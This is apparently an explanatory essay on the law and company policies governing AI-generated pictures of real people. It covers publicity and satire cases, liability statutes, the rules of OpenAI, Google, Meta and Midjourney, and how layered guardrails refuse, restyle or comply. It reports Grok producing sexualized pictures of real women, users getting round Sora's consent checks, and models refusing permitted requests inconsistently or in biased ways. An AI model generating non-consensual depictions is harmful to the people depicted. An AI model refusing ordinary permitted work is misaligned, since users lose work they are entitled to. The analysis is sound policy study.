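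People can sometimes sue over a picture even if their face isn't recognizable in it. In the 1990s Coors ran a beer advertisement with a drawing of an old-time baseball game. The artist had worked from a newspaper photograph of the pitcher Don Newcombe and changed the number on his uniform. In 1998 a federal appeals court let Newcombe's claim go forward because his pitching stance could still identify him. In 1992 the same court had considered a Samsung advertisement that showed a robot in a blond wig, gown and jewelry beside a game-show board. It decided that the robot was not a "likeness" of the hostess Vanna White under California's statute, but that she could sue under the state's broader common-law right because the advertisement evoked her identity.

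A face-recognition program would not have matched the pitcher's stance or the robot to a real person. The courts asked whether people could tell who was meant, including from clothes and setting. A company that relies on a low face-match score to clear an advertisement therefore runs a considerable risk.

These rights mainly cover commercial uses of a person's likeness. California's statute for living people, for instance, covers use on products or in advertising and sales. Someone who generates a drawing of Ali and hangs it at home faces little risk under such laws.

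China's Civil Code, in force since 2021, protects likenesses more broadly. Article 1018 defines a likeness as the external image by which others can identify a particular person, whether in video, sculpture, painting or another medium. Article 1019 forbids vilifying or defacing someone's likeness, or forging it with information technology. It also requires the person's consent to make, use or publish the likeness, unless another law allows otherwise. An earlier Chinese statute barred only use for profit without consent.

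Article 1020 allows reasonable use without consent for purposes such as personal study, classroom teaching and unavoidable depiction in news reporting. It has no exception for satire, though a defendant could invoke its public-interest clause. Read literally, the code requires consent for most uses, so even a ruler could use it to block a caricature.

### What an artist has to add

US courts use the First Amendment to limit the right of publicity. California's *transformative-use test* comes from *Comedy III v. Saderup*, a 2001 decision by the state's supreme court. Gary Saderup had drawn the Three Stooges in charcoal and sold the picture on prints and T-shirts. Comedy III, which owned the rights to the dead comedians' likenesses, sued him. The trial court awarded the company Saderup's $75,000 in profits and attorney's fees.

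The supreme court accepted that Saderup's drawing was expression and not an advertisement, but held that he needed permission unless the work added enough creative elements to be more than a celebrity likeness. The judges asked whether the likeness was one of the "raw materials" of an original work or its "very sum and substance." In close cases, courts can also ask whether the work's market value comes mainly from the celebrity's fame. Saderup lost because he had used his great skill to make a literal portrait, and buyers wanted it because it showed the Stooges.

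Two years later the court applied the same test in *Winter v. DC Comics*. DC had created two villains called Johnny and Edgar Autumn, an obvious reference to the musicians Johnny and Edgar Winter. Like the brothers, they had long white hair and pale faces, but they were half worm and lived underground. The court ruled for DC because the likenesses were only part of a larger story and fans who wanted pictures of the Winter brothers would find the comics a poor substitute. It made no difference whether the comics counted as parody, satire or something else.

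*ETW v. Jireh*, which a federal appeals court also decided in 2003, was about a much more literal picture. Rick Rush had painted Tiger Woods in three poses to commemorate his 1997 Masters victory, with the Augusta clubhouse behind him and past champions such as Jack Nicklaus and Arnold Palmer looking down on him. Rush's publisher, Jireh, sold prints, and Woods's licensing company, ETW, sued under Ohio law. The majority treated the work as a collage about a historic event and its meaning, and ruled for the publisher. Judge Eric Clay dissented because he saw little difference between Rush's painting and Saderup's drawing.

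Saderup and Rush both made recognizable portraits by hand and sold prints of them, so the medium can't explain why Saderup lost and Rush won. The courts compared how much of each work was the celebrity's likeness and how much was something the artist added. A drawing can replace licensed merchandise as easily as a photograph can.

A weakness of the test is that judges, who are not art critics, have to decide how much an artist added. They can reach opposite answers about the same picture, as they did with Rush's painting. The California court said that Andy Warhol's silkscreens of celebrities might qualify because he used distortion and context to comment on fame. A less famous artist who made similar pictures might have trouble persuading a court that they comment on fame.

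Later cases applied the test to video games, which are closer to generated pictures. In 2013 two federal appeals courts ruled against Electronic Arts, which had put realistic digital versions of college football players into its games. The avatars looked like the athletes and played football, which the athletes were known for. Users could change an avatar's appearance, but the company still lost because it had supplied the unaltered likeness.

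These decisions suggest that restyling offers a seller little protection. Someone who generates a conventional charcoal portrait of the Three Stooges and prints it on shirts is in Saderup's position. Someone who asks for half-worm musicians underground would be safer. The outcome is less clear if the user types only a name and the model invents the elaborate setting. The test applies to the finished work, so the setting might count, but a court could also ask whose expression it would be protecting. The February 2026 caricatures are also a hard case because the model gave everybody the same oversized head.

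### Satire and public figures

The leading US case on satire involved a photograph of the preacher Jerry Falwell, which *Hustler* magazine used in a 1983 parody of a liquor advertisement. The parody included an invented interview in which Falwell described drunken sex with his mother in an outhouse. Small print at the bottom called it a parody. A jury rejected Falwell's libel claim because nobody could reasonably have taken the interview as fact, but it awarded him $200,000 for emotional distress.

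In *Hustler v. Falwell* (1988), the Supreme Court unanimously overturned Falwell's award for emotional distress. It held that public figures cannot recover damages for the emotional distress a publication causes unless it contains a false statement of fact and the publisher knew it was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. The justices refused to make an exception for outrageous material, because juries would decide what was outrageous according to their own tastes. They also discussed the history of political cartoons and said public debate "would have been considerably poorer" without them.

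*Hustler*'s story was protected despite its realism because readers could see that it was a joke. The ruling gives much less protection to a person who knowingly circulates a photorealistic fake as news, and it does not settle claims by private people or claims under the right of publicity.

American courts can strike down a law even if it covers only realistic depictions. California banned certain materially deceptive election deepfakes in 2024 and required satirists to label theirs prominently. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody video of Kamala Harris, challenged the law. A federal judge blocked most of it within weeks, partly because a label of the required size would have filled the screen of Kohls's video. The judge struck the law down in 2025.

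The European Court of Human Rights has protected even sexual satire of politicians. In *Vereinigung Bildender Künstler v. Austria* (2007), an association of artists had exhibited a painting by Otto Mühl that showed 34 public figures in sexual positions, including Mother Teresa and several politicians of the far-right Freedom Party. Mühl had painted the naked bodies and used enlarged newspaper photographs for the faces. Walter Meischberger, a former general secretary of the party, sued under Austria's copyright law, which protects a person's image. The Austrian courts banned further exhibition of the painting and awarded him compensation.

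The Strasbourg court found by four votes to three that the ban violated the association's freedom of expression. The majority reasoned that nobody would take the scene for reality and that satire "naturally aims to provoke and agitate." They also found that the painting concerned Meischberger's public role more than his private life, and that viewers could understand it as a counterattack on a party whose members had criticized Mühl's work. The ban also had no limit in time or place. The dissenting judges thought that the painting violated the dignity of the people it showed and that calling it satire did not excuse this.

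The case is a narrow argument against a blanket ban on sexual pictures of real adults. The majority relied on the fact that the painting was obviously unreal and connected to a political quarrel. The court was also reviewing a state's ban, so its decision does not oblige a private company to generate similar pictures.

### Who is liable

The TAKE IT DOWN Act criminalizes knowingly publishing the picture or threatening to do so, but not making it. A company whose generator returns a picture to one user in private has therefore probably not committed the crime. That defense is harder for xAI because @Grok posted its pictures in public threads, though prosecutors would still have to prove that xAI published them knowingly. The Act's 48-hour removal duty mainly applies to platforms for user-generated content, which include X but usually not standalone image generators.

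American companies may also invoke Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online services from most liability for information that somebody else provides. A generator's user provides the prompt and perhaps a photograph, but the model composes the picture, so it is doubtful that the picture comes only from somebody else. Section 230 also has an exception for intellectual property law, and federal appeals courts disagree on whether that exception covers state rights of publicity.

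The NO FAKES Act would make individuals and companies liable for producing or distributing an unauthorized replica, as Donaldson (2026) explains in *Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice*. The 2025 version was narrower for companies that only supply a tool, covering tools designed primarily to make unauthorized replicas of particular people, tools with little other commercial purpose, and tools marketed for that use. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, has a similar rule for technology whose primary purpose is to produce a person's likeness or voice without permission. A general-purpose generator would probably fall outside both rules. The EU's December 2026 ban on nudification tools also applies to the tool, not only to the person who posts the result.

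The Beijing Internet Court has held a company liable for AI companions that users of its app made from a real person's name and pictures. The app let users base companions on real people, and many chose the same television host. Users uploaded the pictures themselves, but the court decided that the company was more than a neutral intermediary because it had designed the rules and algorithms that turned this material into a companion. China's Supreme People's Court publicized the case in 2022 as a model decision.

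Several lawsuits in 2026 dispute whether xAI or its users are responsible for the pictures Grok makes. Ashley St. Clair, a writer who has a child with Elon Musk, sued xAI in New York in January over sexualized pictures that Grok had made of her. Her lawyers call Grok an unsafe product and a public nuisance. Because that argument is about the system's design, it might avoid Section 230. xAI then sued her in Texas, claiming that she had broken its terms of service by suing elsewhere. Jess Asato's claim in the High Court in London is also against the provider, but in July xAI sued a user, arguing that the person who writes the prompt is responsible.

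LeBron James's suit of November 2026 concerns an app's advertising. A company that puts a player's face in its own advertisement has itself used the likeness, and Newcombe's case suggests that using a drawing would not excuse it. A court could therefore decide James's claim without ruling on who is responsible for the pictures that customers make.

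## Whose likeness companies allow, and in which styles

Few generated pictures lead to a lawsuit, so whether someone gets a cartoon of the president asleep at a summit usually depends on a company's rules for its generator. These rules can be much stricter than the law. Companies spread them across usage policies, service terms, help pages and technical documentation, which are not always consistent with each other.

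### What the written rules say

The main likeness rule in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, forbids using someone's likeness without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity." This is a belief threshold, since it depends on whether viewers could take the picture as authentic. The rule gives a person's "photorealistic image" as one example of a likeness, which implies there are others. A fake press photograph of Trump at the summit would break the rule unless he had agreed to it, but the cartoon with the Zs would not. A generated courtroom sketch of a celebrity might also break it.

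OpenAI has a stricter rule for uploaded pictures. Under its *Service terms* (2026), updated on November 13, users may not reproduce anybody's likeness from an uploaded image "without express consent and all necessary rights," with no exception for cartoons or politicians. Someone who types a minister's name and asks for a caricature therefore complies with both documents, but someone who uploads a newspaper photo of the minister to get a better likeness breaks the service terms, even if the two caricatures are equally harmless.

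OpenAI's older guidance also treated uploaded pictures differently from names in text prompts. *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (2025), dated July 22, barred users from editing pictures of real individuals without their explicit consent. It also said that ChatGPT could often depict a public figure from a text prompt, and offered a form for public figures who did not want this. OpenAI's terms for its advertising tools are broader, forbidding any unauthorized "digital replica, voice, likeness, endorsement, or representation" of another person. That would probably cover a drawing like the one Coors used of Don Newcombe.

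Google's general policy, the *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), depends on what the user is trying to do and has no rule on style. It forbids impersonating anyone, "living or dead," to deceive, unless the user discloses the impersonation. It also forbids content that facilitates "the insulting of others," which would cover most political caricature if Google applied it literally. Google may make exceptions for artistic, educational and similar reasons, or when the public benefit clearly outweighs the harm, but it doesn't promise to, so satirists who use its tools have to rely on its discretion.

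Google also has a help page on enforcement with almost the same title, Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*. It lists "using someone's image without their consent" as an example of misuse and does not require an intent to deceive. A user who had read only the policy might not expect that.

Google's developer documentation has the clearest realism threshold. Google Cloud describes a filter on Gemini's image generation that detects "a photorealistic representation of a celebrity" in either the request or the finished picture. Google Cloud's *Responsible AI and usage guidelines for Imagen* describes the same filter for Imagen, another Google image model. On this wording, the filter should block a fake press photograph of a celebrity but allow a cartoon. Google lists no equivalent filter for photorealistic pictures of private people, presumably because its software cannot tell that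 a stranger's face belongs to a particular person.

Developers can add their own limits. According to Google Cloud's *Vertex AI V1 API*, they can let the model generate people of any age, adults only, or no people at all. The setting applies to invented people as well as real ones, so a developer who blocked all people to prevent fake photographs of politicians would also block pictures of crowds and stock-photo models.

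Gemini app users get less guidance. Google's *Generate & edit images with Gemini Apps* suggests naming a style, such as photorealistic, charcoal drawing or cartoon, but has no rule on public figures. It says that people under 18 cannot edit images, but this does not stop an adult from editing a picture that shows a child's face.

The table below compares the fullest of these texts. "Silent" means that the text has no specific rule on the point.

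| Text and date | Public figures | Private people | Uploaded photographs | Minors | The dead | Style or realism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, usage policies (Nov. 20, 2026) | Consent needed if the picture could confuse authenticity | Same rule | Silent | No sexualizing, no shaming of appearance | Silent | Gives a photorealistic image as an example |
| OpenAI, service terms on images (Nov. 13, 2026) | Covered only through uploads | Covered only through uploads | Express consent to reproduce a likeness | Silent | Silent | Silent |
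| OpenAI, image guidance (July 22, 2025) | May ask not to be depicted | No impersonation or harassment | Explicit consent for edits | No sexualizing | Silent | Silent on likeness |
| Google, prohibited use policy (Dec. 17, 2024) | No deceptive impersonation | Same rule | Silent | No content related to child sexual abuse | Same rule as for the living | Silent |
| Google Cloud, Imagen filters (as of July 2026) | Blocks photorealistic celebrities | Silent | Same filters, with a caution about edits | Depends on settings and Google's permission | Silent | Photorealism is the threshold |

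The gaps matter most for dead people and for style. OpenAI's three texts have no rule on dead people, and only two of the five texts mention photorealism in connection with likeness. A user has to infer whether a watercolor of a living senator is allowed.

Other companies have written narrower rules. xAI's acceptable use policy of January 2025 barred pornographic depictions of real people and did not limit the ban to photographs, so a sexual anime picture of a real woman would have broken it. The policy did not prevent the Grok episode. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026), a study of AI providers' terms, cites Grok as evidence that users were ignoring the terms and guardrails were failing. It says little had been done, although xAI had said it would suspend offenders.

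Adobe's *Content policy for artist names, known people, fictional characters* (2026) bars people who submit AI-generated work to Adobe Stock, its stock-image marketplace, from using the names of real known people in their prompts, titles or keywords. The rule applies to drawings as much as to photographs, which makes sense for a business that licenses pictures to advertisers. It doesn't cover pictures people make for themselves with Firefly, Adobe's image generator.

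Microsoft offers OpenAI's image models to business customers through its Azure cloud service. In 2025 its documentation said that the service blocked photorealistic pictures of minors by default, a restriction based on the subject's age instead of fame. Black Forest Labs, the German company that develops Flux, published a list of forbidden uses with one of its open models in August 2024. The list included harassment and non-consensual nudity, without mentioning style. The company can't block requests on a user's own computer, so the list works mainly as a license condition.

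The Chinese company Alibaba released its image model Qwen-Image in August 2025 under the Apache 2.0 license, which has no rules about what users may depict. But providers that offer face editing to the public in China must prompt users to inform the person whose face they edit and to get that person's separate consent. This government requirement has applied since January 2023 and makes no exception for cartoons.

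### From a block on celebrities to an opt-out list

OpenAI once tried to block all pictures of public figures. *Can I generate photos of people through DALL∙E?*, a help page from the University of Hong Kong, explains that a request for "Cristiano Ronaldo" would fail, while a request for a footballer's face would produce a fictional one. The block covered every style, so it stopped a child who wanted a cartoon of Ronaldo for a birthday invitation as well as anyone who wanted to fake a photograph of him.

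On March 25, 2025, OpenAI dropped this block for adult public figures when it launched the new image generator in ChatGPT. It said the change would allow educational, historical, satirical and political uses. Public figures could opt out, and for those who did not, OpenAI applied the safeguards it already used for edits of photorealistic pictures of people, including blocks on erotic and hateful images and on some violent ones.

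OpenAI did draw a line based on realism for children. It aimed to block photorealistic pictures of public figures who were minors, but did not extend that block to cartoons. Users could therefore generate a drawing of a teenage tennis champion holding a trophy, but not a photorealistic picture of the same scene. They could also generate photorealistic pictures of invented children, subject to the other safety rules, as long as they weren't editing a photorealistic picture of a child.

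At the same launch, OpenAI began refusing requests to imitate a living artist's style. Illustrators got this protection automatically, but politicians who disliked being depicted had to fill in a form. The difference makes some sense, because imitation can take work away from illustrators, while a politician's face is a subject of public debate. But it is strange to treat actors like politicians, because actors also earn income from their faces.

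In *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, Joanne Jang, who led model behavior at OpenAI, argued that news, satire and the interests of the person depicted are hard to separate. She said OpenAI wanted a policy that applied to everyone regardless of status, because its staff did not want to be the "arbiters of who is 'important enough'" to be off limits. The opt-out list was meant to let people decide for themselves whether they could be depicted.

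She also argued more generally that people who work at AI companies should not decide what everyone else may create, partly because users always find good uses that the staff had not thought of. She considered some refusals insulting. The model had declined to make someone in a picture heavier or to make a person's eyes look more Asian, which implied that being heavy or Asian was offensive. For decisions involving minors, however, she chose stronger protections.

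The list did not fully avoid the problem Jang raised about who is "important enough," though her argument is attractive. She offered the list to anyone the models could depict, while OpenAI's launch document and the July 2025 guidance offered it to "public figures." If OpenAI limits it to public figures, its staff have to decide whether a regional weather presenter who fills in the form counts as one. If it accepts everyone, it has to handle cases where two people share a name and one of them may be happy to appear in cartoons.

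Opting out also required people to know about the list. A University of Technology Sydney commentary published two weeks after the launch (UTS, 2025) noted the flood of generated public figures and suggested that politicians had either decided against opting out or didn't know they could. Ordinary people also had no easy way to find out whether the model had learned their face. The probes that Alper and colleagues developed a year later need many generated pictures and some programming.

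It is unclear whether the opt-out still works as it did in 2025. OpenAI introduced a single set of usage policies for all its products in October 2025 and revised it in autumn 2026. The current usage policies, the service terms and OpenAI's September 2026 system card for ChatGPT Images 2.5 do not mention the opt-out form. The card lists "fabricated or compromising depictions of real people" among the things its safety tests cover, without distinguishing between styles.

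Some users want OpenAI to make that distinction. In *Feature Request*, a 2026 post on the company's developer forum, tong-118 proposed that OpenAI judge traditional fine art of public figures differently from photorealistic pictures, because a painting is less likely to deceive. Another forum member replied that deepfakes could make this a fine line. A staff member called the idea interesting and passed it on as a feature request. He did not say that OpenAI already made this distinction, although the phrase "confuse authenticity" in its usage policies seems to require it.

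### Sora and the consent of the living and the dead

OpenAI took a different approach with Sora, the video app it launched at the end of September 2025. Living people could opt in by creating a "cameo," a verified likeness of themselves, and choose who could use it. The app initially did not apply this opt-in rule to the dead, and Michigan Public (2025) reported that people made fake footage of Princess Diana, John F. Kennedy, Kurt Cobain and Malcolm X, among others, without anyone's explicit consent.

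The videos of Martin Luther King Jr. caused the most trouble. Biometric Update describes one in which he appeared to steal from a grocery store. OpenAI paused depictions of King in mid-October at his estate's request. In a joint statement quoted by Fortune (2025), OpenAI and the estate acknowledged free speech interests in depicting historical figures but said that famous people and their relatives should ultimately have "control over how their likeness is used." Representatives of other estates could also ask OpenAI not to depict someone.

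Heirs could opt out but were given few details. Fortune noted that it was unclear how OpenAI would distinguish a public figure from a historical one. According to The A.V. Club's *You can't make "disrespectful" videos of Martin Luther King Jr. in Sora*, there was no formal process for opting out, and the estates of the dead had to object instead of being asked first. Some heirs had legal reasons to expect better treatment, because in California they hold the rights to a dead celebrity's likeness for 70 years, according to Michigan Public.

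There are good reasons to listen to families. Two of King's four children are still alive, and a realistic video of their father as a thief could distress them and confuse people who know little about him. But "control" is a broad promise. King's estate has sued news organizations for using the text of his most famous speech, so its interests are partly commercial. A teacher who wants a comic strip of the March on Washington might reasonably object to needing its permission. The statement also sets no time limit, though few people would expect Napoleon's relatives to have a say over pictures of him.

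Considering how realistic a picture is would help to settle many of these cases. A family's objection is strongest when a picture looks like footage of something their relative never did, and much weaker when a textbook drawing shows something the relative really did. OpenAI did not distinguish between the two in its statement or in the pause. This matters less for an app that mostly produced realistic video than it would for an image generator, which people routinely ask for cartoons and paintings.

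The opt-in rule for living people had problems too. In its first three weeks, users got around it to make videos of the actor Bryan Cranston without his consent or any payment to him. MacRumors' *OpenAI Strengthens Sora Protections Following Celebrity Deepfake Concerns* (2025) reports that on October 20 OpenAI issued a joint statement with Cranston, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and several talent agencies, in which the company announced stronger guardrails for people who do not opt in.

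By the following spring the rules were much more detailed. OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely*, published on March 23, 2026, called the verified likenesses "characters." People decided who could use their character and could withdraw that permission at any time. They could also see and delete any video that included it, even another user's unpublished draft. A stricter setting limited embarrassing situations and major changes to the person's appearance. OpenAI tried to block depictions of public figures who had not created a character.

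Users could also upload photographs of family and friends to make videos, after declaring that everyone in the picture had agreed. OpenAI applied stricter guardrails to these videos than to characters, and even stricter ones when a photo showed a child or a young-looking person. In effect, it allowed less when its evidence of consent was weaker. It also said it had made its policies stricter than those for still images because Sora was more realistic and added motion and sound.

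This was probably the most developed consent system any large generator had offered, but OpenAI ended Sora on April 26, 2026, about a month after describing these rules. The November service terms still refer to Sora cameos, a feature that had ended half a year earlier.

### Meta's use of public Instagram accounts

On July 7, 2026, Meta launched Muse Image, the first image model from its Superintelligence Labs, in its Meta AI chatbot. One feature let users tag any adult's public Instagram account and put that person in a generated picture. Meta opted these account holders in by default and quickly drew criticism for it. According to Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent*, Meta did not notify people when someone used their likeness, and account holders who objected had to turn the feature off.

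The next day the talent agency CAA told TheWrap that nobody should use a person's name, image or likeness "without clear, documented consent." Ray (2026) reported in *CAA Calls on Meta to Tighten Muse AI Likeness Protections* that the agency had raised the matter on behalf of its clients. On Thursday SAG-AFTRA urged its members and all other Instagram users to opt out, and posted instructions on how to do so. The actor Hannah Einbinder did much the same on Instagram. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, called the feature an "egregious invasion" of privacy.

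Meta first told Axios that the tool had protections against violent, sexual or defamatory pictures of real people. Alexandr Wang, who heads Superintelligence Labs, said the company was thinking about what to do next. Meta withdrew the feature on Friday, July 10, three days after the launch. It admitted that the feature had "missed the mark" (Bueno Rebolledo and Dey, *Meta scraps AI image feature days after launch following privacy backlash*). SAG-AFTRA called the withdrawal the responsible thing to do.

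Meta's announcement covered only the use of public Instagram accounts. Muse Image also accepted photos as input, so someone who wanted a picture of an acquaintance could presumably still save a photo from her public account and upload it. Even so, the withdrawal probably prevented a lot of unwanted pictures, because many people who would tag a friend's account on impulse won't bother to collect photos of her. Six months earlier, X's "Edit Image" button had made such pictures easy to create, and users made many of them.

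The safeguards Meta described did not address the main complaint. A woman may resent that Meta supplied her photos for a stranger's watercolor of her on a beach, even if the picture is flattering and not violent, sexual or defamatory. Meta had in effect treated a public account as consent. People make their accounts public for many reasons, such as finding customers for a hairdressing business, and few expect strangers to use their photos as reference images.

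Google introduced a similarly convenient feature in the United States a week earlier, but here the person who gives permission is also the main person in the picture. Sharon (2026) announced that Gemini could, with users' permission, find pictures of them in their Google Photos libraries so that they would not have to upload any. Photo libraries also contain many pictures of friends and relatives, and the user's permission doesn't show that those people have agreed.

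### Bans made under outside pressure

Some companies have banned images of real people because of legal and payment pressure more than concerns about style or consent. In May 2025 Civitai, a site where people share open image models, removed content depicting real people, including LoRAs, small add-on files that teach a model a particular face. Civitai cited new laws such as the TAKE IT DOWN Act, but its card processor had also stopped serving it that month, and it needed to satisfy possible replacements.

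Civitai had already prohibited sexual content depicting real people, so the new ban formally affected mainly pictures that had previously been allowed. But the old rule had been hard to enforce, because someone could download a LoRA of an actress from Civitai and make sexual pictures with it at home. A total ban addressed that problem more directly than a rule on finished pictures could. It also removed tools for making harmless fan art, and users re-uploaded thousands of the removed files to Hugging Face, another site for sharing models.

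Midjourney's old ban on Xi Jinping is a more worrying precedent. In 2022 and 2023 the company blocked prompts that named the Chinese leader, although users could make pictures of Trump, Vladimir Putin and many other politicians. Its founder, David Holz, told users that he wanted to minimize drama and that political satire was not acceptable in China. Because Midjourney blocked Xi's name, users couldn't use it to make cartoons of him any more than fake photographs.

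In March 2024, before the US presidential election, Midjourney also began blocking pictures of Trump and Joe Biden. The risk of deception was a better reason to block them, but the ban again covered every style. In both cases, the company protected some of the most powerful people in the world from caricature but not the other people its users depicted.

### Opt-out or opt-in

The case for an opt-out rule is strongest for politicians. Few of them will volunteer to be caricatured, so an opt-in rule lets them prevent satire by doing nothing. An opt-out rule at least requires them to object, and many may not want to be known for banning cartoons of themselves.

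Opt-out is closer to opt-in than it looks, though. A president's staff could fill in OpenAI's form in a few minutes. If the company then refused to depict the president in any style, its users would lose the caricatures just as they would under opt-in. Jang's principle that status should not matter makes this worse, because it gives a head of state the same veto as a gymnast. The July 2025 guidance applied to a public figure's "depiction" and made no exception for drawings. A company could keep most satire by limiting politicians' veto to pictures that could pass for photographs.

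Opponents of opt-out reply that it works too slowly against fakes. The title of Rosenberg's law review post on Sora, *Forgiveness Before Permission*, sums up the complaint. People often don't learn that a generator can depict them until they see the first picture, and by then it may have spread. This argument is strong for photorealistic pictures that could mislead, but much weaker for cartoons, because a politician is harmed little by not being asked before someone makes an insulting one.

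Actors and athletes have a stronger case for an opt-in rule than politicians do, at least for commercial uses. They already license their faces, and they have agents who can answer requests. CAA's demand goes much further, because it covers any use by any third party. A newspaper cartoonist has never needed an actor's documented consent, and it is hard to see why someone who can't draw well and uses a generator instead should need it. CAA also negotiates licenses for its clients, so it has a financial interest in a rule that requires licenses.

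An opt-out list would do very little for private people. Typing an unknown person's name usually produces an invented face, so there is often no likeness to block. The real risk comes from uploaded photographs. To honor an opt-out for those, a company would have to store a face embedding for everyone who had opted out and compare it with every uploaded face. Many people who dislike being turned into pictures would dislike joining such a database even more. They would also have to opt out with each company separately, and the developers of open models could not act on their objections.

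Google lets adults report pictures in which someone has used the Gemini app to generate or alter their likeness without their consent. They have to sign in with a personal account, upload the picture and pass a selfie check to show that they are the person in it. If Google accepts the complaint, it may restrict the account of the user who made the picture. People cannot use this process to have the picture removed.

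That arrangement avoids a permanent list of objectors, but it leaves out some of the people who need it most. A 15-year-old cannot file a complaint. Neither can the family of someone who has died, because the process requires a live selfie. Google does not limit complaints to photorealistic pictures, so in principle a woman could report an anime version of herself. But if software compares her selfie with the drawing, it may fail to recognize her, as the tests of ArcFace on stylized portraits suggest.

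An opt-in rule suits private people better, because they gain little from being depicted by strangers and have few ways to respond. The best objection is the burden on ordinary users. Someone making a birthday card from a group photo would need permission from eleven relatives, and would probably give up or lie. OpenAI's *Creating images* (2025), a guide for people who use ChatGPT at work, advises users to make sure they have permission before using a colleague's likeness. Yet most people who make an affectionate cartoon of a colleague probably don't ask first, and most colleagues probably don't mind.

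Even users who have consent can have trouble proving it. Xerost, in *Licensed celebrity likeness blocked by "prominent individuals" filter*, described a planned video service with a signed license from an artist and the artist's agency. Google's filter rejected the reference photo before generation started. When Xerost asked whether the license could be reviewed, the reply on Google's forum was to contact a sales representative or try another forum. A filter can't determine from a photo whether the famous person in it has agreed, so an opt-in rule without a working review process amounts to a ban.

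A company that makes still images could reduce the burden by using two levels of consent, as Sora does. It could accept a user's word that a friend agrees to a comic-book portrait, but ask for something closer to a verified character before putting that friend into a photorealistic scene. Some users would lie to get the portrait, but the damage would usually be small. If the portrait mocked the friend, for example by adding a pig's snout, the company's rule against harassment would apply even if the user claimed to have permission.

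## How a system refuses, restyles or complies, and how it can be trained

Software has to apply a company's rules about consent and realism to each request. It can comply, refuse, or *restyle*, which means answering a request for a photorealistic picture of a person with a stylized one. Companies can put separate checks around the image model, train the model to choose well among these responses, or remove people's faces from the model.

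### One request through OpenAI's checks

Suppose a user asks ChatGPT for a press photograph of Ruth Hadley, an imaginary senator, asleep at a budget hearing. Several *guardrails*, or checks around or inside the model, could stop or change the output. OpenAI has described its guardrails in system cards since March 2025, and their basic order has stayed much the same.

In the March 2025 version, the chat model could refuse to start the image tool. It could base that decision on the conversation, including Hadley's name, the word "photograph" and anything the user had said about the purpose, such as wanting to fool a local newspaper. Most people who want to deceive will not say so, though. When OpenAI tested the system on adversarial conversations, adding chat refusals prevented a few more violations but also blocked more requests that OpenAI's policy allowed.

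Refusals can also be erratic. In an experiment described in *Physiognomy Revisited* (2026), the models received each portrait and editing request five times under identical conditions. GPT refused more often than Gemini and was less consistent across the repeats. The models refused requests that mentioned "gay" more often than those that mentioned "straight," and requests involving Asian and Hispanic identities more often than those involving Black or White ones. An inconsistent guardrail does little to stop a persistent user, who can ask again, and it is unfair to users who give up after one refusal.

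If the chat model goes ahead, the next guardrails examine the prompt and any uploaded pictures. In the version OpenAI described in September 2026, language models check the request against the policy before it reaches the image model. A *safety reasoning model*, which can interpret text and pictures, then checks everything that enters the image tool.

Names are less informative at this stage than they seem. In *Imagen 3 filter sensitivity*, a post on Google's developer forum, an app developer describes asking for a close-up of "John Smith" with short brown hair and a sharp suit. Google's filter blocked the request with a code that Google Cloud lists for prompts in which it detects a photorealistic celebrity. Several well-known people have been called John Smith, but the developer considered the request entirely ordinary.

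The software may recognize Hadley in an uploaded photograph. If the upload shows Dana, an imaginary dental receptionist, the software can identify it as a photograph of an adult but can't determine who she is or whether she has agreed to anything. OpenAI's September 2026 version also analyzes the uploaded picture and the prompt together to catch malicious edits. This makes sense because either can look harmless on its own. A portrait of Dana at her desk is harmless, and so is the instruction "close the eyes and add some drool" if the picture shows a cartoon dog.

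The safety reasoning model inspects the finished picture before the user sees it. A guardrail can judge how realistic the picture is only at this point. A request for an oil painting may have produced something that looks like a photograph on a phone, or the image generator may have drawn a recognizable senator from a prompt that named nobody.

| Where the check happens | Who is shown | How realistic the picture is | What the user intends |
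|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model | Names and descriptions in the conversation | Only the style requested | Whatever the user has said |
| Prompt and uploads | The same, plus famous faces in uploads | The style requested, and whether an upload looks like a photograph | What the edit would do to the person |
| Finished picture | Famous faces in the picture | How the picture actually looks | The request, but not the later caption |

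The table shows what each guardrail could detect at best, and OpenAI's cards do not report how well any of them recognizes real people.

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains how the company trained Safety Reasoner, an internal reasoning model that evaluates pictures step by step. Safety Reasoner receives the policy together with the content, whereas an ordinary safety classifier learns from thousands of labeled examples and never receives the policy behind the labels. OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner with reinforcement learning, a method in which a model produces answers and receives a score for each, and rewarded it for matching the judgments of human experts.

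The company can therefore change a rule by editing the policy text. If it decided to treat courtroom sketches as records of real events, it could add a paragraph instead of collecting thousands of new examples. But safety reasoning uses a lot of computing power, up to 16 percent of the total in some launches. OpenAI reduces this by using small, fast classifiers to select the content that needs a closer look. It also acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform reasoning from the policy alone.

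This suggests a way to divide the work for pictures of people, although OpenAI has not described one specific to likeness. A trained classifier like the one OpenAI built for uploads in 2025 could detect whether a picture looks like a photograph. The reasoning model could handle questions that depend more on context, such as whether a cartoon of Hadley mocks her vote or her body.

### Returning a drawing instead of a photograph

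A system that recognizes Hadley's name can restyle the picture instead of refusing the request. Stability AI's *Why are my generated images defaulting to cartoon style?*, an undated help page, says the system automatically produces a stylized picture when its confidence is "moderate, indicating that it suspects a public figure is being requested." The aim is to prevent photorealistic pictures of public figures while still giving users something recognizable. The page does not say what happens when confidence is high.

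Restyling is a sensible response to uncertainty because it costs less than refusal when the system is wrong. Suppose a fake photograph of a public figure does 10 units of harm and a drawing does 2. A user who wanted a photograph loses 1 unit by getting a drawing and 2 by getting nothing. If $p$ is the probability that the request really is for a public figure, the expected costs are

$$\text{comply}=10p,\qquad \text{restyle}=1+2p,\qquad \text{refuse}=2$$

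Complying is best when $p$ is below 0.125, restyling when it is between 0.125 and 0.5, and refusing when it is above 0.5. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a company might restyle at moderate confidence. If the drawing does only half a unit of harm, as a cartoon of a sleeping senator might, refusing is never the best choice, and the company should restyle even when it is certain. A company that restyles when it suspects that the picture shows a senator, but refuses when it is sure, must therefore believe that the drawing itself does substantial harm.

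Satirists lose very little from restyling, because a cartoon can make the same point about Hadley. A developer can also restyle without a new model, by adding a style to the prompt before generation.

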